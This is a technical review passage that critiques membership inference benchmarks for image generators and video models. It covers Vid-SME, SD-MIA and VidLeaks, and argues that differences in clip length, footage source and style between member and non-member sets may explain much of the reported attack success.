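The fine-tuning results are good evidence that the attacks can detect membership, but they appear to need more memorisation than a single pass over a huge dataset produces. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with an image generator. After they fine-tuned the model on 633 Pokémon pictures, their best attack caught 99.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate, but no attack caught more than 2.5% of the images from the model's original training.

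Group scores need more caution than single-image scores, because averaging amplifies any remaining shift between the two sets as readily as it amplifies memorisation. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, a single-image AUC of 0.55 becomes about 0.75 for groups of 30 and 0.90 for groups of 100, whatever caused the 0.55. An attack on groups should therefore be compared with a blind classifier that also scores groups.

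New attacks still use the unbalanced sets. *DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026) pastes a small unrelated picture into an image and checks whether the model's description stays with the original content. It reports an average AUC of 0.916 on groups of ten images, using VL-MIA's original Flickr split. Comparing each image with its own altered copy should remove some differences in difficulty. But the added picture may stand out more in a recent photo than in an old COCO one, and the Flickr split cannot separate that effect from memorisation.

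### Image generators on "identically distributed" sets

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, report that their attack, SD-MIA, succeeds on two benchmarks whose members and non-members they describe as identically distributed. SD-MIA has a language model rewrite an image's caption in several ways, generates pictures from the rewritten captions, and compares them with the original image. If a generator has memorised an image with its caption, small changes to the caption should still produce nearly the same picture. The attack's AUC was 0.659 to 0.669 on four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and its true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate was 13.7% to 18.3%.

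Dubiński and colleagues built the LAION-MI benchmark, whose member and non-member captions Das and colleagues could partly tell apart without a model. Before filtering, a simple classifier separated the two sets of captions with 90% accuracy. Dubiński and colleagues searched about 5 million images to find 40,000 members that their classifiers mistook for non-members, which brought the accuracy close to chance. The filtering also reduced a statistical distance between the two sets of captions from 66.4 to 13.5, but two random halves of the same set are only about 9.8 apart.

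SD-MIA starts from the captions, so a difference in caption style between members and non-members could affect its score. Qi and colleagues have some evidence against this. The attack became only slightly weaker when they replaced the original captions with ones from a captioning model, which would describe both sets in the same style. Differences between the images could still contribute to the score.

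The other benchmark, FlickrMIA-25, is harder to defend. Its members come from LAION and its non-members are Flickr photos from 2025, much like VL-MIA's Flickr set. Qi and colleagues filtered the images to bring the two sets' embeddings closer together, and report that a classifier then did little better than chance at telling the sets apart. However, older attacks that use the generator's errors in removing noise from an image gave strange results. One of them, SecMIA, scored between 0.517 and 0.555 on LAION-MI, but 0.347 on FlickrMIA-25 with a newer version of Stable Diffusion. Training on an image should lower these errors, so memorisation would push the score above 0.5. A score so far below 0.5 suggests that the generator makes smaller errors on the new Flickr photos than on the LAION images. If its predictions were reversed, SecMIA would score 0.653, almost as high as SD-MIA's 0.669 on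 the same images.

Qi and colleagues also used FlickrMIA-25 to test SD-MIA on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, where it beat an earlier attack. The developers of these models have not released lists of their training images, so the LAION images are only presumed members. A higher score on these models could mean that they memorised images, or that they draw typical LAION images more faithfully than recent Flickr photos.

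## Video language models: when members and non-members differ in length

Unlike photos, video clips vary in length, and one can last ten seconds while another lasts fifteen minutes. *Vid-SME* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2025) introduced the first membership inference attack designed for video language models and tested it on five of them. Members and non-members differed in average length in all five tests, and in three of them one set's clips were on average more than four times as long as the other's.

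Most video language models start as image models and first train on video during instruction tuning, so the attack targets that stage. The attacker needs the model's next-token probabilities at each position, which most commercial services do not provide in full. Li, Yu and Wang trained three of the models, each on a single dataset, so they knew exactly which clips were members. The other two are the released 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, part of whose training data is public.

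### How the score works

When a language model reads text, there is a correct next token at every position, and many attacks use the probability that the model gave to it. A video frame enters the model as a list of numbers, so there is no correct next token at the positions it occupies. Li and colleagues, a different group, had met the same problem with images and used entropy, which needs no correct answer. Vid-SME applies the idea to video and adds a comparison between the clip played forwards and backwards:

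1. Sample 16 frames, evenly spaced over the whole clip.
2. Estimate the optical flow between each sampled frame and the next, and average its variance. This is the clip's motion. The spread of the frames' average brightness is its brightness variation.
3. Convert these two measurements into two parameters, q and r.
4. Give the model the frames in their natural order with an instruction, and record its next-token probabilities at every video position. Do the same with the frames reversed.
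5. Compute the entropy at each position in both runs, using the clip's own q and r, and subtract the reversed value from the natural one.
6. Average the lowest K% of these differences. Flag the clip as a member if the result is below a threshold.

The entropy is a general form called Sharma–Mittal entropy:

S(p) = [(Σ p_j^q)^((1 − r)/(1 − q)) − 1] / (1 − r)

As before, p_j is the probability of token j. A larger q gives more weight to the likeliest tokens, and a larger r makes the result more sensitive to sharp peaks. As r approaches 1, the formula becomes the Rényi entropy that Li and colleagues used. If q approaches 1 as well, it becomes the ordinary Shannon entropy. The parameters for each clip are

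q = 1 + (highest motion − this clip's motion) / (highest motion − lowest motion)

r = 1 + 0.1 × (this clip's brightness variation − lowest variation) / (highest variation − lowest variation)

The highest and lowest values come from all the clips in the test, both members and non-members. The clip with the least motion therefore gets q = 2 and the one with the most gets q = 1, while r only ranges from 1 to 1.1.

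Li, Yu and Wang expect the model to be more certain about a training clip when its frames are in their natural order, and to lose more of that certainty when they are reversed. Members should then have strongly negative differences between the two orders. They plot this effect for the model trained on CinePile, a dataset of film clips, which is also the test where members and non-members differ most in length.

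Memorisation may not appear at video positions at all. *Black-Box Membership Inference Attacks for Video Training Data* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) gives the training loss for video language models, which covers only the text tokens. Training never directly rewards confident predictions at video positions, so any trace of membership there would be a side effect.

### Clip lengths and results

The table combines the clip lengths with the AUCs for 16 frames. The time between frames is the average length divided by 16.

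| Target model | Mean length, members | Mean length, non-members | Time between frames, members / non-members | Best Vid-SME AUC | AUCs of older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-XL tuned on NExT-QA | 46.01 s | 36.52 s | 2.9 s / 2.3 s | 0.548 | 0.450–0.497 |
| LongVA tuned on captions | 24.18 s | 30.07 s | 1.5 s / 1.9 s | 0.556 | 0.474–0.540 |
| Video-XL tuned on CinePile | 159.80 s | 933.66 s | 10 s / 58 s | 0.840 | 0.479–0.703 |
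| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 116.57 s | 24.79 s | 7.3 s / 1.5 s | 0.601 | 0.233–0.480 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B | 116.57 s | 24.79 s | 7.3 s / 1.5 s | 0.757 | 0.286–0.590 |

The Vid-SME figure is the best of six versions with different values of K. (For the CinePile model, the running text of the paper gives 0.90 and the results table gives 0.840.)

The best AUC is about 0.55 when the two sets have similar lengths, and between 0.60 and 0.84 when one set is more than four times as long as the other. In the LongVA test, the members are captioned clips from the training data of Video-XL, an earlier model, and the non-members come from VDC, a benchmark for detailed captions. The best AUC in that test is only 0.556, so a difference in source is not enough on its own to produce a high score.

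Members and non-members differ in length even in the NExT-QA test, which should be the least confounded of the five because both sets come from one dataset's own training and test splits. Li, Yu and Wang drew random samples of 1,070, 2,140 and 4,280 items from each split, and members averaged 6.1, 9.5 and 5.8 seconds longer, respectively. The splits themselves probably differ, as Dong and colleagues found with audio datasets.

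The NExT-QA model also scored 8.57 points higher on training items than on test items when it saw 16 frames, so it may well have retained something from training. But the gap was largest, at 11.35 points, with only two frames, where the attacks were less effective. Li, Yu and Wang suggest that a model that sees too little of a clip is uncertain about everything and has little memorisation for an attack to detect. That is possible, but then the performance gap can't serve as an independent check on the attack.

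### How length can affect the score

*Think Before Watching* (2026) describes taking a fixed number of frames from every clip as a standard way to feed video to these models. This spaces the frames more widely in longer clips. In the CinePile test, members are film clips of under three minutes, with one frame every 10 seconds, so several neighbouring frames may show the same people in the same room. The non-members come from MLVU, a benchmark for long videos, and average more than 15 minutes. Sixteen frames from such a video are 58 seconds apart and may have little in common, so there is no reason to expect the model to be equally certain about both sets.

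*Apollo* (2024), a study of design choices for video language models, describes the effect as a change in playback speed. When every clip is reduced to the same number of frames, a short clip appears in slow motion and a long one appears sped up. Four models trained on 8, 16, 32 or 64 evenly spaced frames all did worse on video benchmarks than models trained on frames taken at a constant rate, and changing the sampling at test time did not close the gap. These experiments measured general ability, not entropy, but they suggest that frame spacing substantially affects how the models process video.

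Sampling frames at a constant rate would not remove the effect of length either. According to *Apollo*, when a clip needs more frames than such a model can take, often about 64, the model usually gets a limited number of frames spread evenly across the clip. At two frames per second, a 25-second clip gives 50 frames half a second apart. A 117-second clip would need 234, so a model limited to 64 gets frames 1.8 seconds apart. The two clips then differ in both the number of frames and the spacing.

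Subtracting the reversed run is a sensible precaution because it cancels anything that raises the entropy equally in both directions. If long clips are harder, for example, that difficulty should affect both runs. But the subtraction cannot remove an effect of length on how much the order matters. Thirty seconds of a person talking to a camera looks much the same backwards, while sixteen scenes from a fifteen-minute video show a different sequence of events.

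Other work also suggests that the effect of reversing a video varies for reasons other than membership. In *Before It Fades*, Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026) reversed 50 clips and measured how much the internal states of three models changed. The change was large in the middle layers when the question depended on the order of events, such as whether a person was moving downwards. It was much smaller for the same clips when the question was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors. The difference then faded in the later layers, and the models often gave the same answer for both versions of a clip. Shin and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt, while Vid-SME uses the video positions, so the comparison is only indirect.

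Length can also affect the score through the way Vid-SME compares the two runs. It subtracts them position by position, and in the reversed run the positions that held the first frame hold the last. This makes no difference if K is 100, because the average then covers every frame in both runs. For small K, however, the score depends on a few comparisons between different frames. The opening and closing frames of a long video are likely to differ more than those of a short clip, which could make the long video's lowest differences more extreme.

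The motion measurement has a similar problem. Li, Yu and Wang compute optical flow after sampling the frames. Optical flow assumes that both frames show the same objects, slightly displaced, which is often false when the frames are 58 seconds apart. A slow video may therefore get a high motion value because it is long.

### Older attacks that score far below chance

The older attacks in the table include perplexity, Min-K% and MaxRényi-K%, all of which flag a clip as a member when the model's predictions are unusually confident. On LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, all of them had an AUC below 0.5. The lowest, 0.233, came from averaging the highest 60% of the Rényi entropies. With 869 members and 869 non-members, the standard error is about 0.014, so this result is 19 standard errors below chance.

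Reversing that attack's predictions gives an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.601 for Vid-SME on the same clips. The ordinary entropies therefore separate the two sets better than Vid-SME does, but the model is less certain about the members, whereas memorisation should make it more certain. Length could explain this, because the members average 117 seconds and the non-members 25, and the model may be less certain about longer clips, whose frames are more widely spaced.

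This explanation can be checked against the other models. The paper lists 30 versions of the older attacks, but five have the same results as others listed under different names, which leaves 25 distinct versions.

| Target model | Longer set | Older attacks below 0.5 | Older attacks above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA model | members, slightly | 25 | 0 |
| LongVA model | non-members, slightly | 10 | 14 |
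| CinePile model | non-members, by far | 1 | 23 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | members, by far | 25 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-34B | members, by far | 20 | 5 |

On the LongVA and CinePile models, one attack scored exactly 0.500. Most attacks score below chance when the members are longer, and nearly all score above it when the members are much shorter. The attacks are closely related, so each row is closer to one observation than to 25. Li, Yu and Wang conclude from these swings that the older attacks are inconsistent and unreliable. They are unreliable as tests of membership, but their scores seem to follow fairly consistently which set is longer, or something that goes along with length.

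The swings also affect the paper's main comparison. Li, Yu and Wang report that Vid-SME improves the AUC on the 34B model by 28.3%, from the best older attack's 0.590 to 0.757. A simple older attack, based on the gap between the model's two highest probabilities, scored 0.286 on that model, or 0.714 when reversed. Vid-SME's score is 6% higher than that reversed score. On the NExT-QA model, the lowest older score, 0.450, becomes 0.550 when reversed, and Vid-SME's best is 0.548. The reversed scores show how easy it is to tell the two sets apart, but they don't make the older attacks better tools, because an attacker without labelled examples would not know when to reverse them.

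The true positive rates are odd too. On the CinePile model, the best older attack had an AUC of 0.703 but caught only 3 of 502 members (0.6%) at a 5% false positive rate, where random guessing would catch about 25. Although the model was usually more confident about members, the clips it was most confident about were nearly all non-members. The non-members cover nine kinds of video, and a few of them may be so static or repetitive that almost any model would be confident about them. Vid-SME caught 42.0% of members at the same false positive rate, so its score on these clips is more than a slight refinement of the older ones.

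### Why adjusting for motion is not a control

Vid-SME measures each clip's motion and brightness and uses them to adjust its formula, but this does not control for differences in motion and brightness between members and non-members.

Suppose the model chooses among four tokens. It gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 when the frames are in natural order, and 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 when they are reversed. Suppose also that it makes these same predictions for the clips with the most and the least motion in the test, and that r is 1 for both.

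| Clip | q | Entropy, natural order | Entropy, reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liveliest | 1 | 0.94 | 1.33 | −0.39 |
| Stillest | 2 | 0.65 | 1.27 | −0.62 |

The model treated both clips identically, but the still clip gets a lower score, which makes it look more like a member. If the members in a test were stiller than the non-members, a shift like this could separate the two sets without any memorisation. With other probabilities the shift could be smaller or go the other way, but motion would still affect the score.

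Li, Yu and Wang use a smaller q for fast-moving clips because these clips tend to make the model's predictions flatter, and a smaller q makes the entropy more sensitive to unlikely tokens. With r at 1, reducing q never lowers the entropy of a given set of probabilities. The adjustment therefore raises the entropy of fast-moving clips, which already tends to be higher. This widens the gap between fast-moving and still clips in each run, whereas a control for motion would remove it.

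To control for motion, an evaluator would compare member clips with non-member clips that have about as much motion, or estimate the usual score of a non-member with as much motion as a given clip and subtract that from the clip's score. Either method uses motion to decide what to compare a clip with, and doesn't change how the model's behaviour is measured.

The scaling also makes a clip's score depend on which other clips the evaluator included in the test set. If one shaky clip has a motion value of 100 and the others have values between 0 and 10, the others all get a q between 1.9 and 2. Without the shaky clip, their q values spread over the whole range from 1 to 2. An auditor with a single clip therefore could not calculate its score without choosing a reference set.

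Li, Yu and Wang ran the attack on NExT-QA with q fixed at 2 and r at 1 for every clip, and its performance dropped. They take this as evidence that adjusting q and r for each clip is essential. The adjustment could help because it brings out memorisation more clearly, or because the two splits differ in motion and the adjustment adds that difference to the score. The paper's dataset statistics cover length and frame rate but not motion, so the experiment does not distinguish these explanations.

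### How much length can explain

The best argument for Vid-SME is that its results don't swing with length as those of the older attacks do. The version that averages the lowest 60% of differences scored above 0.5 on all five models: 0.548, 0.544, 0.765, 0.596 and 0.673, in the order of the results table. Members are much shorter than non-members in the CinePile test and much longer in the LLaVA-NeXT-Video tests, so an attack that always favoured short clips, or always long ones, would have scored below 0.5 on at least one of these tests.

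This is some evidence, but it comes from only four different pairs of member and non-member sets, because the two LLaVA-NeXT-Video models share the same clips. If the differences within each pair were equally likely to push the score above or below 0.5, all four scores would be above 0.5 one time in sixteen. The sets also differ in ways other than length.

The CinePile clips average 23.98 frames per second, the usual rate for cinema, and the MLVU clips average 29.05, which suggests that the test compares professionally shot film with a much more mixed collection. The frame rate cannot affect the model's predictions directly, because the model receives only 16 still frames. In the LLaVA-NeXT-Video tests, the members come from Video-Instruct-100K, which has several questions per video. Li, Yu and Wang kept the question with the longest text for each video and chose the non-members at random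 from another dataset's captions. Differences in the text may also contribute to the results, since Vid-SME's AUC on the 34B model ranged from 0.692 to 0.729 across three wordings of the instruction when the model received eight frames.

The five models also differ in how they were trained and in their tasks, which include answering questions, putting events in order and writing captions. The clips were identical for the two LLaVA-NeXT-Video models, so the length difference was the same, yet Vid-SME's best AUC was 0.601 on the smaller model and 0.757 on the larger. The larger model may have memorised more, or it may respond more strongly to differences between long and short clips. A blind baseline would give the same score for both models, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

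Length could therefore plausibly explain much of the pattern, but the data do not isolate its effect. The paper reports only average lengths, and computing an AUC for length alone requires the length of every clip. Anyone with the clips could measure those lengths.

Li, Yu and Wang list distribution shift between members and non-members among the difficulties of evaluating attacks on video models. They note that evaluators of text and image attacks can generate non-members with other models, but that this is still hard for video. They add in their limitations that imperfectly aligned member and non-member sets may not fully reflect how severe the privacy risk is. The mismatch can lead to an overestimate of the risk just as easily as the underestimate their wording suggests.

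When Wang and colleagues kept Video-Instruct-100K as the source of members but took non-members from another benchmark, Vid-SME's best AUC fell from 0.601 to 0.550 on the 7B model and from 0.757 to 0.555 on the 34B model. These drops give some idea of the size of the problem. Song and colleagues went further for their own attack and selected members and non-members of similar length.

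## Text-to-video models: stock footage against YouTube clips

A text-to-video model generates footage that an attacker can compare with a clip frame by frame, whereas a video language model only describes the clip. *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026; also USENIX Security 2026) presents an attack based on this comparison. (These are not the Wang and colleagues who retested Vid-SME.) The attack reached AUCs of up to 0.98, and the paper concludes that the models memorise their training clips. In every test, however, the members came from one collection of footage and the non-members from another.

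They chose three open models whose developers had disclosed the training data:

- **AnimateDiff.** Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AnimateDiff*, took the image generator Stable Diffusion, froze its layers, and added a module that learns motion from WebVid-10M, a collection of about ten million stock clips.
- **InstructVideo.** Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *InstructVideo*, started from ModelScopeT2V, a model that had already trained on WebVid-10M. They fine-tuned it on about 20 WebVid clips for each of 45 animal species, using a network that predicts which pictures people will like.
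- **Mira.** Its developers trained the whole model on MiraData, a collection of longer and livelier clips.

### How the attack works

1. Ask a public captioning model to describe the target clip. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro, because a filmmaker who wants to check a model has the clip but usually not the caption the model trained on.
2. Give the caption to the text-to-video model several times and collect the generated videos.
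3. Measure how closely the generated frames resemble the target clip.
4. Measure how much the generated videos differ from one another.
5. Combine the two measurements into a membership score.

For step 3, the attacker extracts M keyframes from the target clip and compares their CLIP embeddings with that of each generated frame. Only the K most similar keyframes count:

resemblance of generated frame i = average of the K largest values of cos(g_i, f_1), …, cos(g_i, f_M)

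Here g_i is the generated frame, f_1 to f_M are the keyframes, and cos is the similarity between two embeddings. The clip's score is the average over all generated frames. Wang and colleagues expect a model to memorise a few striking frames of a clip, which an average over every frame would hide.

In step 4, the attacker gives each generated frame after the first a consistency value, the average of its similarity to the previous frame and to the first frame. At each frame position, the attacker takes the standard deviation of this value across the repeated videos, then averages the results over all positions to get a stability score. A low score means the model generates much the same scene every time, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. The target clip affects the score only through its caption, so two clips with the same caption would get the same score, apart from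 random variation.

Wang and colleagues combined the measurements in three ways. The supervised attack trains a small neural network on the frame-by-frame scores of clips whose membership is known, about 500 members and 500 non-members per model, with a fifth held back for testing. The reference-based attack uses only known non-members and measures how far a clip differs from them. The query-only attack uses no clips of known membership and adds the two scores with fixed weights.

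### Two kinds of footage

All the non-members come from Panda-70M. Chen, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Panda-70M*, made it by cutting 3.8 million videos from HD-VILA-100M, a collection of mostly YouTube videos, into 70.8 million short clips. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *MiraData*, compared it with the two collections that supplied the members:

| Collection | Role in the tests | Average length | Resolution | Motion (optical flow) | Original captions |
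|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVid-10M | members for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo | 18.0 s | 360p | 1.08 | 12 words, from the web |
| MiraData | members for Mira | 72.1 s | 720p | 5.22 | 318 words, machine-written |
| Panda-70M | non-members for all three | 8.5 s | 720p | 4.37 | 13 words, machine-written |

The WebVid clips are about twice as long as the Panda-70M clips and have a quarter of the motion. They also carry a visible watermark from the stock site. *Open-Sora* (2024), a report on an open video generator, describes them as low-resolution and watermarked. Chen and colleagues describe their Panda-70M clips as free from watermarks.

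The difference in length could raise the members' resemblance scores directly. In ordinary video files, a longer clip tends to have more keyframes, and the attack counts only the best matches. If a clip's keyframes vary randomly in how similar they are to a generated frame, the best three average about 0.34 standard deviations above the mean when there are four keyframes and about 0.92 when there are eight. A clip twice as long would then score higher even if the model had never trained on either. The effect would be small for a steady stock clip whose keyframes all look alike. Length is unlikely to explain the whole result, because a supervised attack using the plain average over all frames still reached an AUC of 0.893 on AnimateDiff.

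Some "non-members" in Mira's test may also overlap with the model's training data, because Ju and colleagues took 195,000 of MiraData's roughly 790,000 clips from HD-VILA-100M, the same collection that Panda-70M comes from. The sizes of the two collections suggest that this affects at most a few per cent of the non-members.

### The attack and the blind classifier

Wang and colleagues recognised that the two sources differ and trained a blind classifier to measure the difference. The classifier is a small neural network whose only input is an embedding of each clip from VideoCLIP, a counterpart of CLIP for whole videos. The table compares the classifier with the supervised attack.

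| Target model | Blind AUC | Resemblance alone, AUC | Stability alone, AUC | Full attack, AUC | Blind, true positives at 1% false positives | Full attack, true positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 0.6839 | 0.9219 | 0.7675 | 0.9346 | 3.36% | 49.58% |
| Mira | 0.8205 | 0.8173 | 0.7464 | 0.8745 | 7.00% | 12.00% |
| InstructVideo | 0.7527 | 0.9729 | 0.8407 | 0.9804 | 2.38% | 45.00% |

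They argue from these results that distribution shift cannot explain the attack's success. They treat the blind AUC as an upper bound on how well the differences between the collections could separate the clips, and the attack's AUC exceeds it on all three models. The blind classifier also does best on Mira, where the attack does worst, so the attack's success does not seem to increase with the size of the shift. The blind classifier also identifies few members at a 1% false positive rate.

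The AUC gap of 0.054 on Mira could well be chance, since the test set has only about 100 members and 100 non-members, which gives each AUC a standard error of nearly 0.03. The resemblance score alone does slightly worse than the blind classifier. The gaps on the other two models are much too large to be chance. On AnimateDiff, the percentages are consistent with the attack catching 59 of 119 members and the blind classifier catching 4.

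The true positive rates are also unstable with so few non-members. Wang and colleagues describe the supervised attack as a theoretical upper bound on performance, but on InstructVideo it detected 45.00% of members, while the query-only attack detected 62.28%.

The AUCs also vary between tests more than they should. On InstructVideo, the stability score alone reached 0.7932 in the query-only test and 0.9131 in the reference-based test. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of calibration in the query-only test. But calibration can't change the AUC, which depends only on how the clips are ranked, because subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation leaves the ranking unchanged. The difference must have another cause, most likely the choice of clips, since the reference-based test used only a fifth of the non-members. On the other two models, the same score differs by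 9 to 12 points between the two tests.

### Why the blind AUC is a lower bound

Other features can separate two sets much better than an embedding does, as the texture measurements on VL-MIA's DALL-E images showed. Wang and colleagues still kept the phrase "upper bound" in the USENIX Security version of their paper.

VideoCLIP embeddings are designed to match videos with text, so they probably capture what happens in a clip better than details such as a watermark. A detector for the WebVid watermark might separate WebVid from Panda-70M almost perfectly. The classifier was also trained on only about 800 clips at a low learning rate, so it may be much less accurate than the embeddings allow.

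The results for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo give another reason to doubt the bound. Both tests compare WebVid with Panda-70M, but the blind AUC is 0.68 for AnimateDiff and 0.75 for InstructVideo. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score to InstructVideo's fine-tuning on animals, which suggests that its members include many animal clips. If they do, a good classifier should easily tell them from a random sample of YouTube footage, and 0.75 is a low score. Otherwise, the same two collections produced quite different scores, and neither can be the highest a classifier could achieve.

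### A generator that makes everything look like its training data

Even an excellent blind classifier could not show whether the attack detects membership or only the difference between stock footage and YouTube clips. The classifier measures how different the two collections are, but the attack's score depends on how similar each collection is to what the model generates.

Suppose a model has learned from millions of stock clips to give every video a steady camera, soft light and a single subject. If an attacker asks it for a man repairing a bicycle, the result will look a lot like a WebVid clip of that scene and less like a shaky YouTube clip of it with text across the screen. But it will look just as much like a stock clip of a bicycle repair that was never in the training data, so the resemblance score detects the domain rather than a memorised clip.

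WebVid's watermark is a visible example of such learning. *I2V-Adapter* (2023) reports that the watermark "inevitably" appears in videos from models trained on WebVid. To keep it out of AnimateDiff, Guo and colleagues first trained a small add-on network on single WebVid frames to absorb the collection's look, then removed the add-on when generating videos. The watermark appeared in the output with the add-on at full strength and faded as they turned it down.

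The watermark may matter little in these tests. AnimateDiff normally runs without the add-on, and Yuan and colleagues found that their fine-tuning weakened the watermark in InstructVideo's output. Framing, lighting and camera movement could also distinguish stock footage from YouTube clips, and they are harder to notice.

Using a caption may even make the attack better at detecting domain than the blind classifier. The caption gives the generated video, which looks like stock footage, the same subject as the target clip, so any remaining difference is mostly style. Comparing the two could separate stock footage from YouTube clips more reliably than a single embedding that mixes subject and style.

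A domain effect could also explain why the attack is weakest on Mira. WebVid is fairly uniform, while MiraData combines free stock footage, which supplies more than half of its clips, with films, city tours, scenes from game engines and clips from HD-VILA-100M. A model trained on that mixture has a less uniform style, and some of its training footage comes from the same source as the non-members. A classifier could therefore easily tell members from non-members even though the model's output resembles both. This would produce the mismatch between blind and attack scores that Wang and colleagues take as evidence against a domain effect.

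Memorised frames are a less obvious explanation for AnimateDiff's high resemblance score, because the layers that mostly determine what a frame looks like come from Stable Diffusion, and Guo and colleagues froze them before training on WebVid. The motion module could still have stored some of the content of individual clips. But Stable Diffusion was trained on web images selected for visual quality, so its output may resemble polished stock footage more than YouTube clips whether or not the motion module was trained on WebVid.

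Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning InstructVideo on human preferences increases memorisation. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it repeatedly on the same few hundred clips. They added noise to a clip, had the model restore it, and adjusted the model to make the restored frames more appealing. This did not reward the model for reproducing the clips. Running the attack on ModelScopeT2V, the model before fine-tuning, as well would show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

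One check by Wang and colleagues counts against a simple explanation based on picture quality. Compressing the AnimateDiff test videos lowered the supervised AUC only from 0.935 to 0.917, and reducing their resolution lowered it to 0.925. However, CLIP already shrinks frames before comparing them, and both changes leave style and subject intact.

### Non-members from the same collection

The decisive experiment would keep the model, the members and the attack, and replace the Panda-70M clips with WebVid clips that the model did not train on. The made-up cases below show why this would work. They assume normally distributed scores with equal spread, and express the gap between members and non-members in standard deviations.

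| Gap due to domain | Gap due to memorisation | AUC against Panda-70M | AUC against held-out WebVid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

An AUC of 0.92, which is what the resemblance score alone reached on AnimateDiff, fits all three rows. The last column distinguishes them.

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, ran the equivalent experiment on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took members from LAION, the model's training collection, and non-members from MS COCO. Two attacks based on the model's errors in removing noise had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76. With non-members from LAION's sister collection instead, the AUCs fell to 0.52 and 0.54. The share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from about 30% to 1.3%, close to chance.

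One attack, which trains a classifier on the model's internal features, kept some of its signal. In a fresh sample from LAION, it flagged 70% of members and 27% of non-members, while a blind classifier flagged 46% and 39%. On held-out WebVid clips, an attack could therefore fail as completely as the first two did or keep part of its advantage.

The experiment looks feasible for AnimateDiff. WebVid has a validation set, and *Motion-Adaptive Temporal Attention for Lightweight Video Generation with Stable Diffusion* (2026) uses 400 captions from it to evaluate models. It also retrained AnimateDiff's motion module on 100,000 WebVid videos, so researchers could train a copy on known clips and hold others out. A model trained on so few clips might memorise more of each one than the released version did, and the results would not transfer directly.

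Getting the videos may be harder. WebVid's creators distributed links and captions. According to the survey *Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025), these may have been unavailable since February 2024, when the stock footage company Shutterstock sent a cease-and-desist request. Evaluators would also have to remove near-duplicates of training clips.

### Better results with the wrong captions

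The models trained on particular captions, so an attacker who has those captions might be expected to do best. Wang and colleagues tested this on AnimateDiff by repeating the attack with captions from different sources:

| Caption given to the model | Supervised AUC | Supervised, true positives at 1% false positives | Query-only AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption from the dataset | 0.8906 | 32.77% | 0.8067 |
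| Gemini caption with 30% of words removed | 0.9034 | 34.35% | 0.8253 |
| Gemini caption | 0.9346 | 49.58% | 0.8292 |
| Doubao caption (ByteDance's model) | 0.9806 | 62.57% | 0.8525 |

The attack was weakest with the original captions. Wang and colleagues suggest that these captions are too short and vague to bring out what the model memorised, while a detailed caption forces it to reconstruct specific features of the scene.

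*ViLL-E* (2026), a study of video retrieval, shows how much captions of the same clip can differ in detail. The original caption of one stock clip gives little more than a city, a date and a note that the road was filmed while driving. Claude 3 Sonnet's caption describes the tree-lined road, the ornate buildings and the rising sun in nearly 70 words. A text-to-video model given the second caption will probably generate something closer to the clip.

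A more detailed caption would raise the scores of non-members as well as members, so it helps the attack only if it raises the members' scores more. Memorisation is one possible reason for such a gap. Another is that Gemini and Doubao may describe stock footage and YouTube clips differently. A steady shot of one subject is easier to describe completely, and easier to generate from its description, than a clip of someone talking in front of a cluttered background with text on the screen. The stability score is especially sensitive to these differences because it depends on the target clip only through the caption.

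The supervised attack also gained the most from better captions. Its AUC rose by 0.09 between the original captions and Doubao's, compared with 0.046 for the query-only attack. The supervised attack learns from labelled clips, so it can use any pattern that distinguishes the two sources, including patterns unrelated to memorisation. Its larger gain could also mean that it is better at using a real signal.

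If the model had memorised clips together with their captions, the original captions should have been good triggers. In the image tests by Qi and colleagues, replacing the original captions with generated ones made the attack slightly weaker. The opposite result here is some evidence for the domain explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because WebVid's captions may be too vague to identify a clip.

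A blind classifier trained only on the Gemini or Doubao captions would show whether the captions reveal the source. Generating captions of the same length and format for both sets would remove part of any difference between the sets, but not the difference in what the clips show.

### What direct evidence of copying looks like

Two years before *VidLeaks*, researchers were already looking for copied training clips in generated videos. Early work by Rahman, Perera and Patel examined examples from developers' websites and counted a video as copied only if it reproduced a training clip's content and motion together. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, separated the two. (They are a different team from the creators of Panda-70M.)

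- **Content memorisation** means that at least one generated frame reproduces a frame of a training clip. They compared every generated frame with every training frame using SSCD, a network built to recognise copies of an image even after cropping or shifting, and kept the highest similarity. A value above 0.4 counted as a copy.
- **Motion memorisation** means that the movement closely matches a training clip, even if the objects look different. They compared the optical flow over three consecutive pairs of frames and kept the best match. A value above 0.5 counted as a copy.

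They checked both measures against human judgments of 1,000 generated videos. The content measure matched those judgments with an AUC of 0.995. The motion measure reached 0.974 after they excluded still scenes and camera pans, in which the whole picture moves one way. Without that filter it reached 0.758, because unrelated videos often share these movements. Such movements are common in stock footage, so even a direct search for copied motion has to account for which movements are typical of the domain.

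To find copies, Chen and colleagues looked for the most duplicated clips in WebVid and used 500 of their captions as prompts:

| Model | Generated videos with copied content | Generated videos with copied motion |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScopeT2V | 18.02% | 33.10% |
| LaVie | 20.21% | 25.25% |
| VideoCrafter1 | 3.81% | 19.25% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 3.93% | 22.68% |
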